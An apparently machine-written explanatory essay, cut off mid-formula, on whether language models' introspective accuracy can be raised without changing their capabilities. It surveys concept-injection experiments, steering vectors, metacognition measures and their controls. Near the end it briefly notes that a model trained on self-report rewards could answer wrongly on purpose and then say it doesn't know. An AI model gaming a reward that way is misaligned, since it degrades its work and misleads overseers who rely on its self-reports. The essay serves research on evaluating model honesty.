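# Can a Language Model's Introspective Accuracy Be Raised Independently of Its Capabilities?

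## What introspective accuracy is and what it means to raise it alone

A large language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. People can also ask it whether its last answer was right, what is going on inside it, or why it preferred one option to another. Introspective accuracy is how well its answers to such questions about itself match the facts. Capability is how well it does ordinary tasks, on tests that include no questions about itself.

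Researchers have tried to raise introspective accuracy through internal interventions, which change a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) or its weights (the numbers it learned in training) but not the wording of the prompt. It is unclear whether these interventions leave capability unchanged. In *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay on training models to explain themselves, Li (2024) lists as an open problem whether skill at explanation will interfere with general language ability, and expects experiments to settle it.

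Some of a model's reports about itself can be checked. If a student asks a model for the boiling point of a compound and then asks whether its answer was right, the model's "yes" is a report about its own answer, and the student can check it against a reference table. Similarly, a researcher can add a pattern representing the concept "ocean" to a model's activations while it runs, then ask whether it detects anything unusual. Nothing in the text reveals the pattern, but the researcher knows the right answer because they added it. Most of what a model says about itself cannot be checked in either way, and people cannot tell from ordinary conversation whether a report is true or a plausible invention.

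### Errors, internal states and reasons

The student's question about an error is about what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. They distinguish type-1 performance (how well someone does a task) from type-2 performance (how well that person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones). Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed work that applies such measures to language models in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found the models' type-2 performance generally weak to moderate.

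The researcher's question is about an internal state that is present in the activations only during one stretch of text. The facts about that state come from the intervention itself or from an instrument that reads the activations.

Learned preferences and reasons last longer. They are dispositions that training leaves in the weights, and they appear as patterns across many answers. Li gives the example of a model that diagnoses acid reflux. Suppose the model tends to change its diagnosis to match the user's suggestion, even when the clinical evidence supports a different one. An accurate report would then include the user's suggestion as an influence on the diagnosis. A researcher can check the report by removing the suggestion and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

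Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model could become good at flagging its wrong answers and still give a false account of why it reached them.

### Reading and changing a model from the inside

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the vector has 5,120 numbers and passes through 64 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

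Concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations. They usually find it by subtracting one set of activations from another. For example, *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes running the model on prompts that ask it to talk about cats and on matching prompts that ask it to talk about anything, then extracting the main direction in which the activations differ. Researchers can check the "cat" vector by adding it while the model writes, which makes the model start discussing cats unprompted.

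The size of the addition matters as much as its direction. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, write the operation as

h ← h + α · r · v

where h is the residual stream at a token, v is a direction of length one, r is the typical length of the model's own vectors at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 1 the addition is as long as an ordinary activation; at α = 4 it is four times as long, which is a large disturbance.

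A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to read a property off a model's activations. Rubin and colleagues used one to test how often a model fails to report something about its activations because the information is missing. They showed OLMo nine numbered sentences, altered the activations on one of them, and asked the model which one it was. Early in training, the probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, exactly chance. By the end of base training, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had none. The probe's success shows that the information was present in the activations, but not that the model uses the same information when it answers.

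This research also often uses the logit lens and LoRA adapters. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to the residual stream at a middle layer, showing which word would come out if the network stopped there. This gives a rough idea of which layer forms a correct answer, or which later layer overwrites it. A LoRA adapter fine-tunes a model with less compute by keeping the original weight matrix W fixed and training only an added product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, W has about 26 million entries, and an adapter of rank 16 adds about 164,000, or 0.6%. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes before-and-after comparison easy. However, a small number of added weights can still change behaviour a great deal, so a small adapter doesn't guarantee that capability has survived.

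### Lindsey's concept injection experiment

An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prompted most of this work. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) built a vector for each of 50 random words. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, recorded its activations just before the reply began, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result was a direction specific to that word.

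Lindsey then told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so on half the trials, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply. The other trials served as sham trials and were identical except that no vector was added.

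A second model graded the replies. A reply succeeded only if it answered yes, named the concept, stayed coherent, and reported the detection before using the concept's word. Without that last condition, a model could read its own output and infer the injection from it. In one failed trial with "amphitheaters", the model denied any injection, wrote that its state felt like its typical amphitheaters, and only then changed its answer.

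Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. None of the production Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 sham trials. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, but this is far below 20%, and a model would almost never also name the right word by chance. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best.

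The model failed four times as often as it succeeded. It usually didn't report weak injections. Sometimes it denied any injection but mentioned something related to the concept in the denial, as when injecting "ocean" produced a remark about calm seas. Strong injections disrupted its responses. With "dust", it described a speck of dust as if it could see one, and at higher strengths it wrote gibberish.

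Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and it did not answer yes more often. This suggests that the injection doesn't merely make the model more likely to say yes. The model might also claim a detection because doing so lets it talk about a word it was already likely to say. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to invite the model to discuss a concept of its choice whenever it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported detections on 18% of 50 trials.

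Smaller models do less well on the first check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), by Ely Hahami, Ishaan Sinha and Lavik Jain, compared the injection question with control questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, injection made "yes" answers more likely in general. Stronger injection increased this bias without making the model more sensitive to the injection itself. Hahami and colleagues say that larger models may not have this problem. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, supports this possibility, since the open models in that study detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives across varied prompts.

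Detecting an injected concept is also different from identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ran more than 87,000 injection trials on two open models and concluded that the models could detect that something was off without reliably naming what it was. Lindsey saw a hint of this too. Opus 4.1 claimed to detect an injected concept on 9 of 100 trials with sufficiently strong random vectors, which don't represent any concept, and the words it then offered ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no pattern.

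### The four criteria

Lindsey proposed four conditions that a self-report must meet to count as introspective awareness, including accuracy, grounding and internality. A self-report is accurate if it is true. It is grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. When a transformer model says it is a transformer, the report is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its architecture. A self-report is internal if the causal path from the state to the report stays inside the network and does not run through text the model has already written.

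The remaining condition, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. Lindsey requires that a model represent the fact that it has a thought before it reports the thought. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", asks what it is thinking about, and it replies that it is thinking about love. The reply is true and grounded, but the model may have begun a stock sentence and completed it with the most likely word, without first representing that it had the thought.

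Concept injection tests grounding well because the researcher controls the cause. Even *Introspection or entropy*, a critical essay whose author repeated the experiment on an open model, accepts the evidence for accuracy and grounding. Requiring detection before the word appears meets the internality criterion. The evidence for metacognitive representation is indirect. A vector for "ocean" makes a model more likely to talk about oceans, but not more likely to say "yes", so a correct "yes" suggests some intermediate step. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not show that step directly.

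The model's report that something happened may come only from a generic alarm for unusual activity. Whether that counts as introspection is partly a matter of definition. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, argue that it does if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the disturbance into an answer. That seems reasonable for the report that something happened, but it gives no reason to trust the model's account of what happened.

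Opus 4 and 4.1 are 2025 models, and much stronger ones have followed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, one of the safety reports Anthropic issues with new models, the model repeatedly asked that its self-reports be checked against evidence of its internal states. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions frequent remarks that it cannot introspect reliably, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions the model's worry that it answers positively only because of its training. These remarks are not detection rates, and a model could learn to express doubt without its other self-reports becoming more accurate. The 20% figure therefore shows that grounded reports of this kind can occur, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would occur in a current frontier model.

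### Four outcomes of an intervention

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and then marks the answers it thinks are wrong. At first it marks a tenth of its right answers and a tenth of its wrong ones, so the marks carry no information about which answers are wrong. After a researcher intervenes, the model marks half of its errors. The invented figures below show four different ways this could happen.

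| Outcome | Right answers | Errors marked | Right answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 800 | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Selective gain | 800 | 100 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Joint gain | 900 | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Trade-off | 600 | 200 of 400 | 60 of 600 |
| Change of wording | 800 | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 |

Raising introspective accuracy "independently of capabilities" means producing a selective gain, in which introspective accuracy rises and capability stays the same. In a joint gain, both rise, which is welcome but leaves it unclear whether the model became better at judging itself or only more capable. In a trade-off, introspective accuracy rises but capability falls. In a change of wording, the model catches as many errors as in the selective gain, but only because it now marks half of all its answers as doubtful. These marks are as uninformative as before,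 so counting only caught errors would make the change look like a success.

Researchers also have to check that the model's capabilities have not declined, including on tasks it was not trained on. A fine-tuned model may keep its score on its training questions but get worse at programming. If a researcher adds a steering vector only while the model is reporting on itself, ordinary tasks run on the unmodified model, so performance on them is unaffected. If the vector stays on all the time, or the researcher changes the weights permanently, any loss of capability has to be measured. Even when only measured introspective accuracy rises, the gain can come from a causal bypass, in which the intervention produces correct reports by a route that does not pass through the state they describe.

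### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that introspective accuracy and capability can change independently, while the strong claim is that they depend on separate mechanisms inside the model.

There is decent evidence that capability can improve without introspective accuracy improving too. Liu and colleagues cite work in which long chains of reasoning improved models' performance but made their self-assessment worse. Anthropic found Opus 5 more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but slightly more prone to invent facts, and observed it stating answers confidently when it was unsure. In Lindsey's comparison of models, the two most capable did best, but among the rest capability predicted performance poorly. Versions built on the same pretrained model also differed according to their later training, and base models, which have had none of that training, showed no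 net ability to detect injections.

None of this shows that a model's introspective accuracy can improve while its capabilities stay the same, which is what matters most to someone who wants more truthful self-reports. A model can get better at chemistry without getting better at judging its chemistry, but it doesn't follow that the reverse is possible. Only an intervention that improves introspective accuracy alone would show that, and one well-controlled case would be enough.

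The strong claim requires much more. Zou and colleagues come closest to describing parts dedicated to introspection. In three open models, they altered the activations at one of ten positions, or at none, and asked the model for the position. A set of 32 attention heads (components that carry information between tokens), about 3 to 4% of each model's total, influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it named. But these heads may also serve other purposes. Zou and colleagues liken the position-selecting heads to the ones models use to find a passage in ordinary text, which suggests that the machinery is shared with other tasks. Lindsey found that Opus 4 and 4.1 can disown words that an experimenter has put into their replies, and that this behaviour was most sensitive to interventions at an earlier layer than the one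 that worked best for detecting injected concepts. Self-report may therefore rely on several mechanisms, with no single faculty to separate from the rest.

The weak claim could hold even if the strong one is false. In Rubin and colleagues' early checkpoint, a simple classifier could identify the location of the disturbance, but the model's answers did not reflect it. An intervention that only carried this information through to the answer would raise introspective accuracy and could leave capability unchanged, even if the network had no separate mechanism for introspection.

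## Measuring self-knowledge separately from ability

To detect a gain in self-knowledge alone, researchers need a measure that does not rise just because the model knows more or says "I know" more readily. Psychologists have long had the same problem when studying people. A student who gets 90% of answers right and is sure of all of them will score well on most simple measures of self-knowledge, even if they cannot tell which answers are wrong.

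### Hits, false alarms and type-2 d'

A model's self-knowledge can be scored by agreement, the share of questions on which it says "I know" and is right or says "I don't know" and is wrong. This score can favour a model whose reports are useless. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first always says "I know", so it scores 80%. The second says "I know" for 64 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones, and "I don't know" for the rest, including the other 12 wrong ones. It scores only 76% (64 + 12), but someone who trusted only the answers it claimed to know would be right 64 times out of 72, or 89% of the time.

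Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a better score. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, define the type-2 hit rate H as the share of right answers that a person is confident about, and the type-2 false-alarm rate F as the share of wrong answers that the person is confident about. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The selective model has H = 64/80 = 0.8 and F = 8/20 = 0.4, so its type-2 d' is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. For the model that always says "I know", both rates are 1. Strictly speaking z(1) is infinite, but any model that says "I know" equally often for right and wrong answers has a d' of 0, and the constant "yes" is the limit of that case.

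This d' measures sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion separately measures how readily the model answers yes, and agreement depends on both. If the selective model answered "I know" more readily, for 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, its agreement would rise from 76% to 82% while its d' barely changed.

Real models show the same problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) gave models trivia questions and asked in a separate conversation whether they knew the answers, so that no model was defending an answer it had just given. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest agreement of the three commercial models they tested, at 90.71%. But it answered 92.68% of the questions correctly, so always saying yes would have raised its agreement by about two points. Its d' was only 0.68, the lowest of the three.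 Park and colleagues treat a d' of about 0.5 as low, 1 as moderate and 2.5 as close to perfect. The published rates imply that Gemini said yes for 97% of the questions it answered correctly and 88% of those it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about as accurate. Its agreement was much lower, at 81.87%, but its d' was higher, at 0.95.

| Model | Answers right | "I know" when right | "I know" when wrong | Agreement | Type-2 d' |
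|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "I know" (invented) | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Selective (invented) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 76% | 1.09 |
| Selective but readier (invented) | 80% | 95% | 70% | 82% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 97% | 88% | 90.71% | 0.68 |

Type-2 d' removes the effect of the confidence criterion only if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers are both normally distributed with equal variance, and Fleming and Lau report that they generally are not. When this assumption fails, a change in readiness to report high confidence can be enough to shift type-2 d'.

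The type-2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that assumption, but needs confidence ratings on a graded scale. The researcher draws the line between "confident" and "not confident" at every possible level and plots H against F for each. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Measuring metacognitive performance* gives the measure's key advantage over simple correlations as its independence from a general preference for high or low ratings, which holds in theory but only partly in practice. When Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded people's ratings to make them more confident overall, their type-2 AUROC rose by about half a standard deviation.

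### Why calibration error misleads

Standard evaluations of a model's confidence use calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates a problem with this measure using two hypothetical models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Model B reports 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, and is right 80% of the time. A's calibration error is zero and B's is 16 percentage points, yet a user can use only B's confidence to decide which answers to check.

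Calibration error also changes with knowledge. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of 10 points. If it learns enough facts to be right 90% of the time, the error falls to zero even though its self-reports haven't changed. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, has a similar weakness. Fleming and Lau break it into three parts, one of which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). That part shrinks from 0.16 to 0.09 as accuracy rises from 80% to 90%.

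Calibration still matters to anyone who acts on a model's stated confidence. A model that assigned 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one would have perfect sensitivity, but most users would misread those numbers. Lower calibration error, however, is poor evidence that a model has become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Taking ability out of the score

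Type-2 d' and AUROC also depend on how well the model does the task. Someone who guesses at random between two options is right half the time but cannot tell which guesses were right. As performance on the task improves, fewer correct answers are lucky guesses, so confidence can better separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence. Suppose the observer has to say whether a picture shows A or B, and receives one number as evidence, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −d'/2 for A or +d'/2 for B. Here d' is the type-1 d', the sensitivity on the task itself. The observer says B if the number is above zero, and is confident if the number is more than 1 away from zero.

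The observer's type-2 d' doubles between a hard task and an easier one, although the observer judges the evidence perfectly on both. On the hard task, with a type-1 d' of 1, the observer is right 69% of the time and confident in 45% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones, which gives a type-2 d' of 0.65. On the easier task, with a type-1 d' of 2, the observer is right 84% of the time and confident in 59% of the right answers and 14% of the wrong ones, which gives a type-2 d' of 1.30.

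People show the same pattern. Rahnev compared hard and easy versions of the same tasks in three large datasets. Five uncorrected measures, including type-2 AUROC, all rose on the easier versions, by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations on average. An intervention that makes a model better at chemistry should therefore raise its type-2 AUROC on chemistry questions even if it doesn't improve self-knowledge. An uncorrected measure cannot distinguish this joint gain from a selective one.

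Meta-d' corrects for this. Signal detection theory predicts the curve of hits against false alarms that an ideal observer's confidence would trace for any given type-1 d' and criterion. The researcher finds the ideal observer whose curve matches the collected confidence ratings, and that observer's type-1 d' is the meta-d'. Meta-d' has the same units as d', so the two can be compared as a ratio, meta-d'/d', which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. If a model has a task d' of 2 but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d' of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, meaning that 30% of the evidence behind its answers is not reflected in its confidence.

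Correcting for task performance can reverse a conclusion. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, while AUROC rose and fell with task performance. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the first task than Mistral had on the second, but a lower ratio.

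Rahnev found that the ratio slightly over-corrects, falling by about 0.2 standard deviations as tasks get easier. Subtracting d' from meta-d' over-corrects about three times as much. If an intervention changes accuracy a lot, no formula fully corrects for the change.

### Open-ended questions

Meta-d' has a larger limitation for language models, because it requires a choice between two options. A question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" doesn't offer two options, so there is no type-1 d' to divide meta-d' by. Researchers can still calculate a ratio by relabeling the answers "correct" and "incorrect", but Cacioli argues that the result is almost meaningless. Both d' and meta-d' then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps their ratio near 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of Cacioli's study used the ratio this way.

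The replacement is a measure from information theory:

metacognitive information = (U − U′) / U

U is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right before the model reports its confidence, and U′ is the average uncertainty afterwards. In the worked example, 80 right answers out of 100 give U = 0.72 bits. The selective model's reports of "I know" or "I don't know" reduce the uncertainty by about 12%, to U′ = 0.64 bits, while always reporting "I know" doesn't reduce it at all.

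This measure doesn't assume normal distributions and works for any kind of question, but it still varies with ability. For the ideal observer above, it rises from 4% on the hard task to 13% on the easy one. To rule out a joint gain in ability and self-knowledge on open-ended questions, a researcher therefore has to design the study to hold accuracy steady.

Cacioli applied the measure to four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, over 224,000 trials, and measured confidence as the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer. The models did not report this confidence themselves, so the results concern how much information such a report could draw on. The share of uncertainty removed ranged from 15% to 30% on one set of trivia questions.

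A marking error largely explains why earlier versions of the study found that more accurate models had less informative confidence. The automatic marker often missed right answers inside longer sentences, overlooking 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's. After a correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on one dataset and was zero on the other. Any intervention that changes the length of a model's answers could create a false result in the same way.

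### Models that are better at one than the other

Many reports describe models whose accuracy and self-knowledge diverge. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 20 models and 524 questions. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The score was the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones.

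The study describes the two rankings as largely inverted. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for self-monitoring, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for self-monitoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked sixth for accuracy but last of the 19 ranked models for self-monitoring, because it kept nearly all its answers. The ranking leaves out DeepSeek R1, which answered almost perfectly and then withdrew more than 90% of its answers.

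"Inverted" is too strong, since the same study reports a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and the withdrawal score. With 20 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.6. The study also supports its claim by citing the inverse pattern that Cacioli later withdrew.

Some individual scores depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with an average of 39 points over five tasks, but it scored 93 on one task and averaged 26 on the other four. On the task where it scored 93, it got 86 of 88 questions right (97.7%), then withdrew both wrong answers and six right ones. Accurate models make few errors, so a test of self-knowledge needs many questions or harder ones.

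A single model's accuracy can also change without a similar change in its self-knowledge. Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Accuracy fell in all four models, but in three of them metacognitive information stayed nearly constant over most of the temperature range.

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) reports a more dramatic case. Models completed word pairs, sometimes by copying a word they were given and sometimes by inventing one. Later in the conversation, they had to say which words were their own and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When Llama 3.3 70B received feedback on its answers, its ability to tell the two kinds of word apart (type-1 d') rose from 2.01 to 2.28. But its type-2 AUROC was 0.34, and a score below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers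 than on right ones.

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low score to pooling rather than to a loss of self-knowledge. The score combined the model's own words with words it was given, and the model's typical confidence differed between the two. Among the words it was given, confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without. Each conversation also had only ten test questions, and conversations without errors were excluded from the AUROC. A pooled score can therefore fall even when self-knowledge has improved within part of the data.

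These results are evidence against a close link between accuracy and self-knowledge, but they don't show that an intervention can change one without changing the other. Models differ in size, training data and the behaviour their developers rewarded, any of which could affect both. Cacioli's battery is consistent with three explanations: accuracy and monitoring may really trade off in the strongest models, training for accuracy may weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, or some model families may respond differently to the keep-or-withdraw question. Even if the correlation across models were zero, a given steering vector or fine-tuning run could still reduce accuracy. The changes within one model are closer to the evidence needed, but temperature and feedback are not internal interventions. Temperature also changed accuracy without changing the information in confidence, whereas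 the goal is to improve self-knowledge without changing accuracy.

### Sham trials and the affirmative-bias control

Reports about internal states need somewhat different controls. In concept injection experiments, the hit rate is how often the model reports an injection on injection trials, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reports one on sham trials. Without sham trials, a model that always reported an injection would get a perfect score.

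Sham trials alone cannot show whether an injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, because they involve no injection. If an injection has this effect, the model will say yes more often on injection trials without having detected anything. The affirmative-bias control tests for this by making the same injection while asking an unrelated question whose answer is plainly no.

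*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that injections biased Llama-3.1-8B towards "yes" about as much on unrelated questions as on the detection question. The paper measured how far each injection moved the model's logit for "yes" relative to "no" (logits are the raw numbers that the model turns into probabilities). If any upward movement counted as a detection, the model was 97.3% accurate for the strongest injections at the first layer. But those injections moved the score by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the unrelated ones. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of r = 0.999, and the average difference between them was practically zero. A user would not have seen 97.3% accuracy either, because the score began at −3.96 and the model still leaned towards "no" after an average shift of 3.19.

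Larger open models seem less biased. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the check with 20 questions on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B and found very little bias. Injection noticeably raised Llama's rate of "yes" answers on only one question, whether snakes have eyelids, and only to 11.2%.

*Introspection or entropy* argues that counting "yes" answers can hide a general bias toward "yes". If an injection adds 3 to the yes-minus-no score of every question, a factual question that starts at −10 goes from a 0.005% chance of "yes" to 0.09%, which nobody would notice, while a detection question that starts at −2 goes from 12% to 73%. The essay therefore compares the shifts in scores. Across 14 open models, the detection question's score shifted no more than those of the factual questions on average, but results for individual models ranged from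 +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one.

According to the essay, injection makes models less sure of everything, so their firm answers, whether "yes" or "no", drift towards the opposite answer. In several models, injection did push the answer to "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", which a simple bias towards "yes" cannot explain. Other models' answers shifted in ways that fit neither explanation. A careful control would include some questions whose correct answer is "yes" and some whose correct answer is "no", all of which the model initially answers with about as much certainty as the detection question.

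The essay also describes a control for identification, in which the model gets a question about "oceans" after an injection of either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models gave significantly more "yes" answers when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

A model might also notice that something is odd without being able to tell whether the cause is internal. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tests this by adding trials that alter the input text instead of the activations. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between "no intervention" and "hidden intervention", it chose "hidden intervention" on 36% of trials with altered activations, 33% of trials with altered text and 20% of trials with neither. When it could also choose "altered text", its answers on both kinds of altered trial were close to random guesses among the three options. Without the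 altered-text trials, the gap between 36% and 20% would have looked like a modest ability to detect changes to activations.

### Sentence localization and strength comparison

Another way to deal with a bias towards "yes" is to avoid yes-or-no questions. In sentence localization, the task Rubin and colleagues gave OLMo, the model has to identify which of several numbered sentences the researcher added a vector to. The researcher tests every position in turn, so a preference for the first sentence, for example, cannot raise the average accuracy. With ten sentences, chance accuracy is 10%. In strength comparison, the researcher injects the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asks which injection was stronger, and then swaps the strengths and asks again. Chance accuracy on this task is 50%.

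Hahami and colleagues found that on these tests the same Llama-3.1-8B, with no special training, located the injected sentence up to 88% of the time and picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It succeeded only when they injected at early layers, and its accuracy fell to chance by the middle of the network. The model therefore had some usable information about the injection, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question reflected none.

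Neither test requires the model to identify the injected concept, so a model can do well by finding whichever sentence looks unusual. The headline figures also come from the best of many combinations of layer and strength. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters located the sentence 100% of the time at its best setting before any fine-tuning, but only 16.8% of the time on average over all settings. A researcher who compares the best setting after an intervention with the average from before it could report a large gain even if the intervention had no effect.

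### A fair before-and-after test

The cleanest test of an intervention on error reports keeps the answers fixed. The researcher records the unmodified model's answers once, then asks for a judgement of each answer with the intervention off and again with it on. Accuracy can't change, so any rise in type-2 AUROC must come from the judgements. This works well for steering, because a researcher can apply it during the report alone. It works less well for fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model would be judging answers it might no longer give.

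If the model has to answer afresh, the researcher can match accuracy instead. Psychologists do this by adjusting difficulty during the test. *The development of metacognitive ability in adolescence* used a visual task that got harder after two right answers in a row and easier after each wrong one, which kept everyone near 71% correct. With a language model, the researcher can give the improved version harder questions until both versions are right equally often. The questions within each test should be similarly difficult. Otherwise, as Park and colleagues warn, a model can score well by doubting whatever looks hard, without using any information about what it knows.

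Training creates a further risk, because a model rewarded only when its self-reports match its performance can earn the reward by answering wrongly on purpose and then saying that it doesn't know. Park and colleagues, who train models on such reports, therefore also reward correct answers.

Tests of reports about internal states need sham trials and affirmative-bias questions both before and after the intervention. Raising detection from 20% to 60% achieves little if false alarms rise from 0% to 50%. Researchers should also fix the layers and strengths in advance, or report the average over all of them.

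Finally, the test needs to bound how much capability the model may have lost. "No significant drop" isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real drop. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 80%, using different questions before and after leaves an uncertainty of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Reusing the same questions shrinks it to about 1.2 points if only 4% of the answers change between right and wrong.

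Servajean and Servajean use a rule that would suit this purpose. They choose in advance a range of differences too small to matter, and call a difference negligible only if its whole confidence interval falls inside that range. If the interval crosses the edge, the result is inconclusive. The comparison should include tasks unrelated to the intervention and use the exact version of the model that produced the better self-reports. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, for example, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0 to 7.8 points, depending on the training recipe.

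## Evidence from brains that self-knowledge can change while performance holds

Neuroscientists have tried to change self-knowledge without changing performance in people, monkeys and rats. Fleming and Dolan (2012) reviewed the human research in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* and concluded that the accuracy of people's judgements about their own performance can vary separately from the performance itself. Some of that research compares people who differ in many other ways, which leaves the same doubts as comparing different language models. The most relevant studies examine brains altered by damage, a drug, a magnetic pulse or training. They show fairly convincingly that self-knowledge can get worse while performance holds, but the evidence that it can get better is much weaker.

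### Damage that spares the task

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven people who had lost tissue in the anterior prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, to surgery for tumours or epilepsy. For comparison, they also tested 11 people with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In a perception task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In a memory task, they studied 50 words, then saw a series of word pairs, picked the word they had studied from each pair, and rated their confidence on the same scale.

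On the dots, the group with anterior prefrontal damage had a metacognitive efficiency (meta-d'/d') of 0.46, against 0.88 for healthy people and 0.84 for the temporal group. All three groups were right about 65% of the time. The prefrontal group's confidence was a weaker guide to whether they were right, but they hadn't simply become more cautious, since all three groups were about equally confident on average. On the word pairs, the prefrontal group's efficiency was 1.04, which is normal.

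The equal accuracy is not much of a finding in itself, because the computer kept adjusting the difficulty of the dots task to hold everyone near the same score. People with worse perception would have needed a larger difference between the circles to reach that score. The prefrontal group needed an average difference of 3.7 dots and the healthy group 3.5, so the prefrontal group's perception seems to have survived. Any study that adjusts difficulty to match accuracy, including a study of a language model, also needs to compare the difficulty levels.

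Rats can't rate their confidence, but they can bet time on it. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained rats to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. After a correct choice, water arrived at an unpredictable moment within eight seconds. After a wrong one it never came, and nothing told the rat so. A rat that doubts its choice should therefore give up sooner and start a new trial. Lak and colleagues worked out the best time to leave:

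waiting time = τ · ln[ C/(1 − C) · (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

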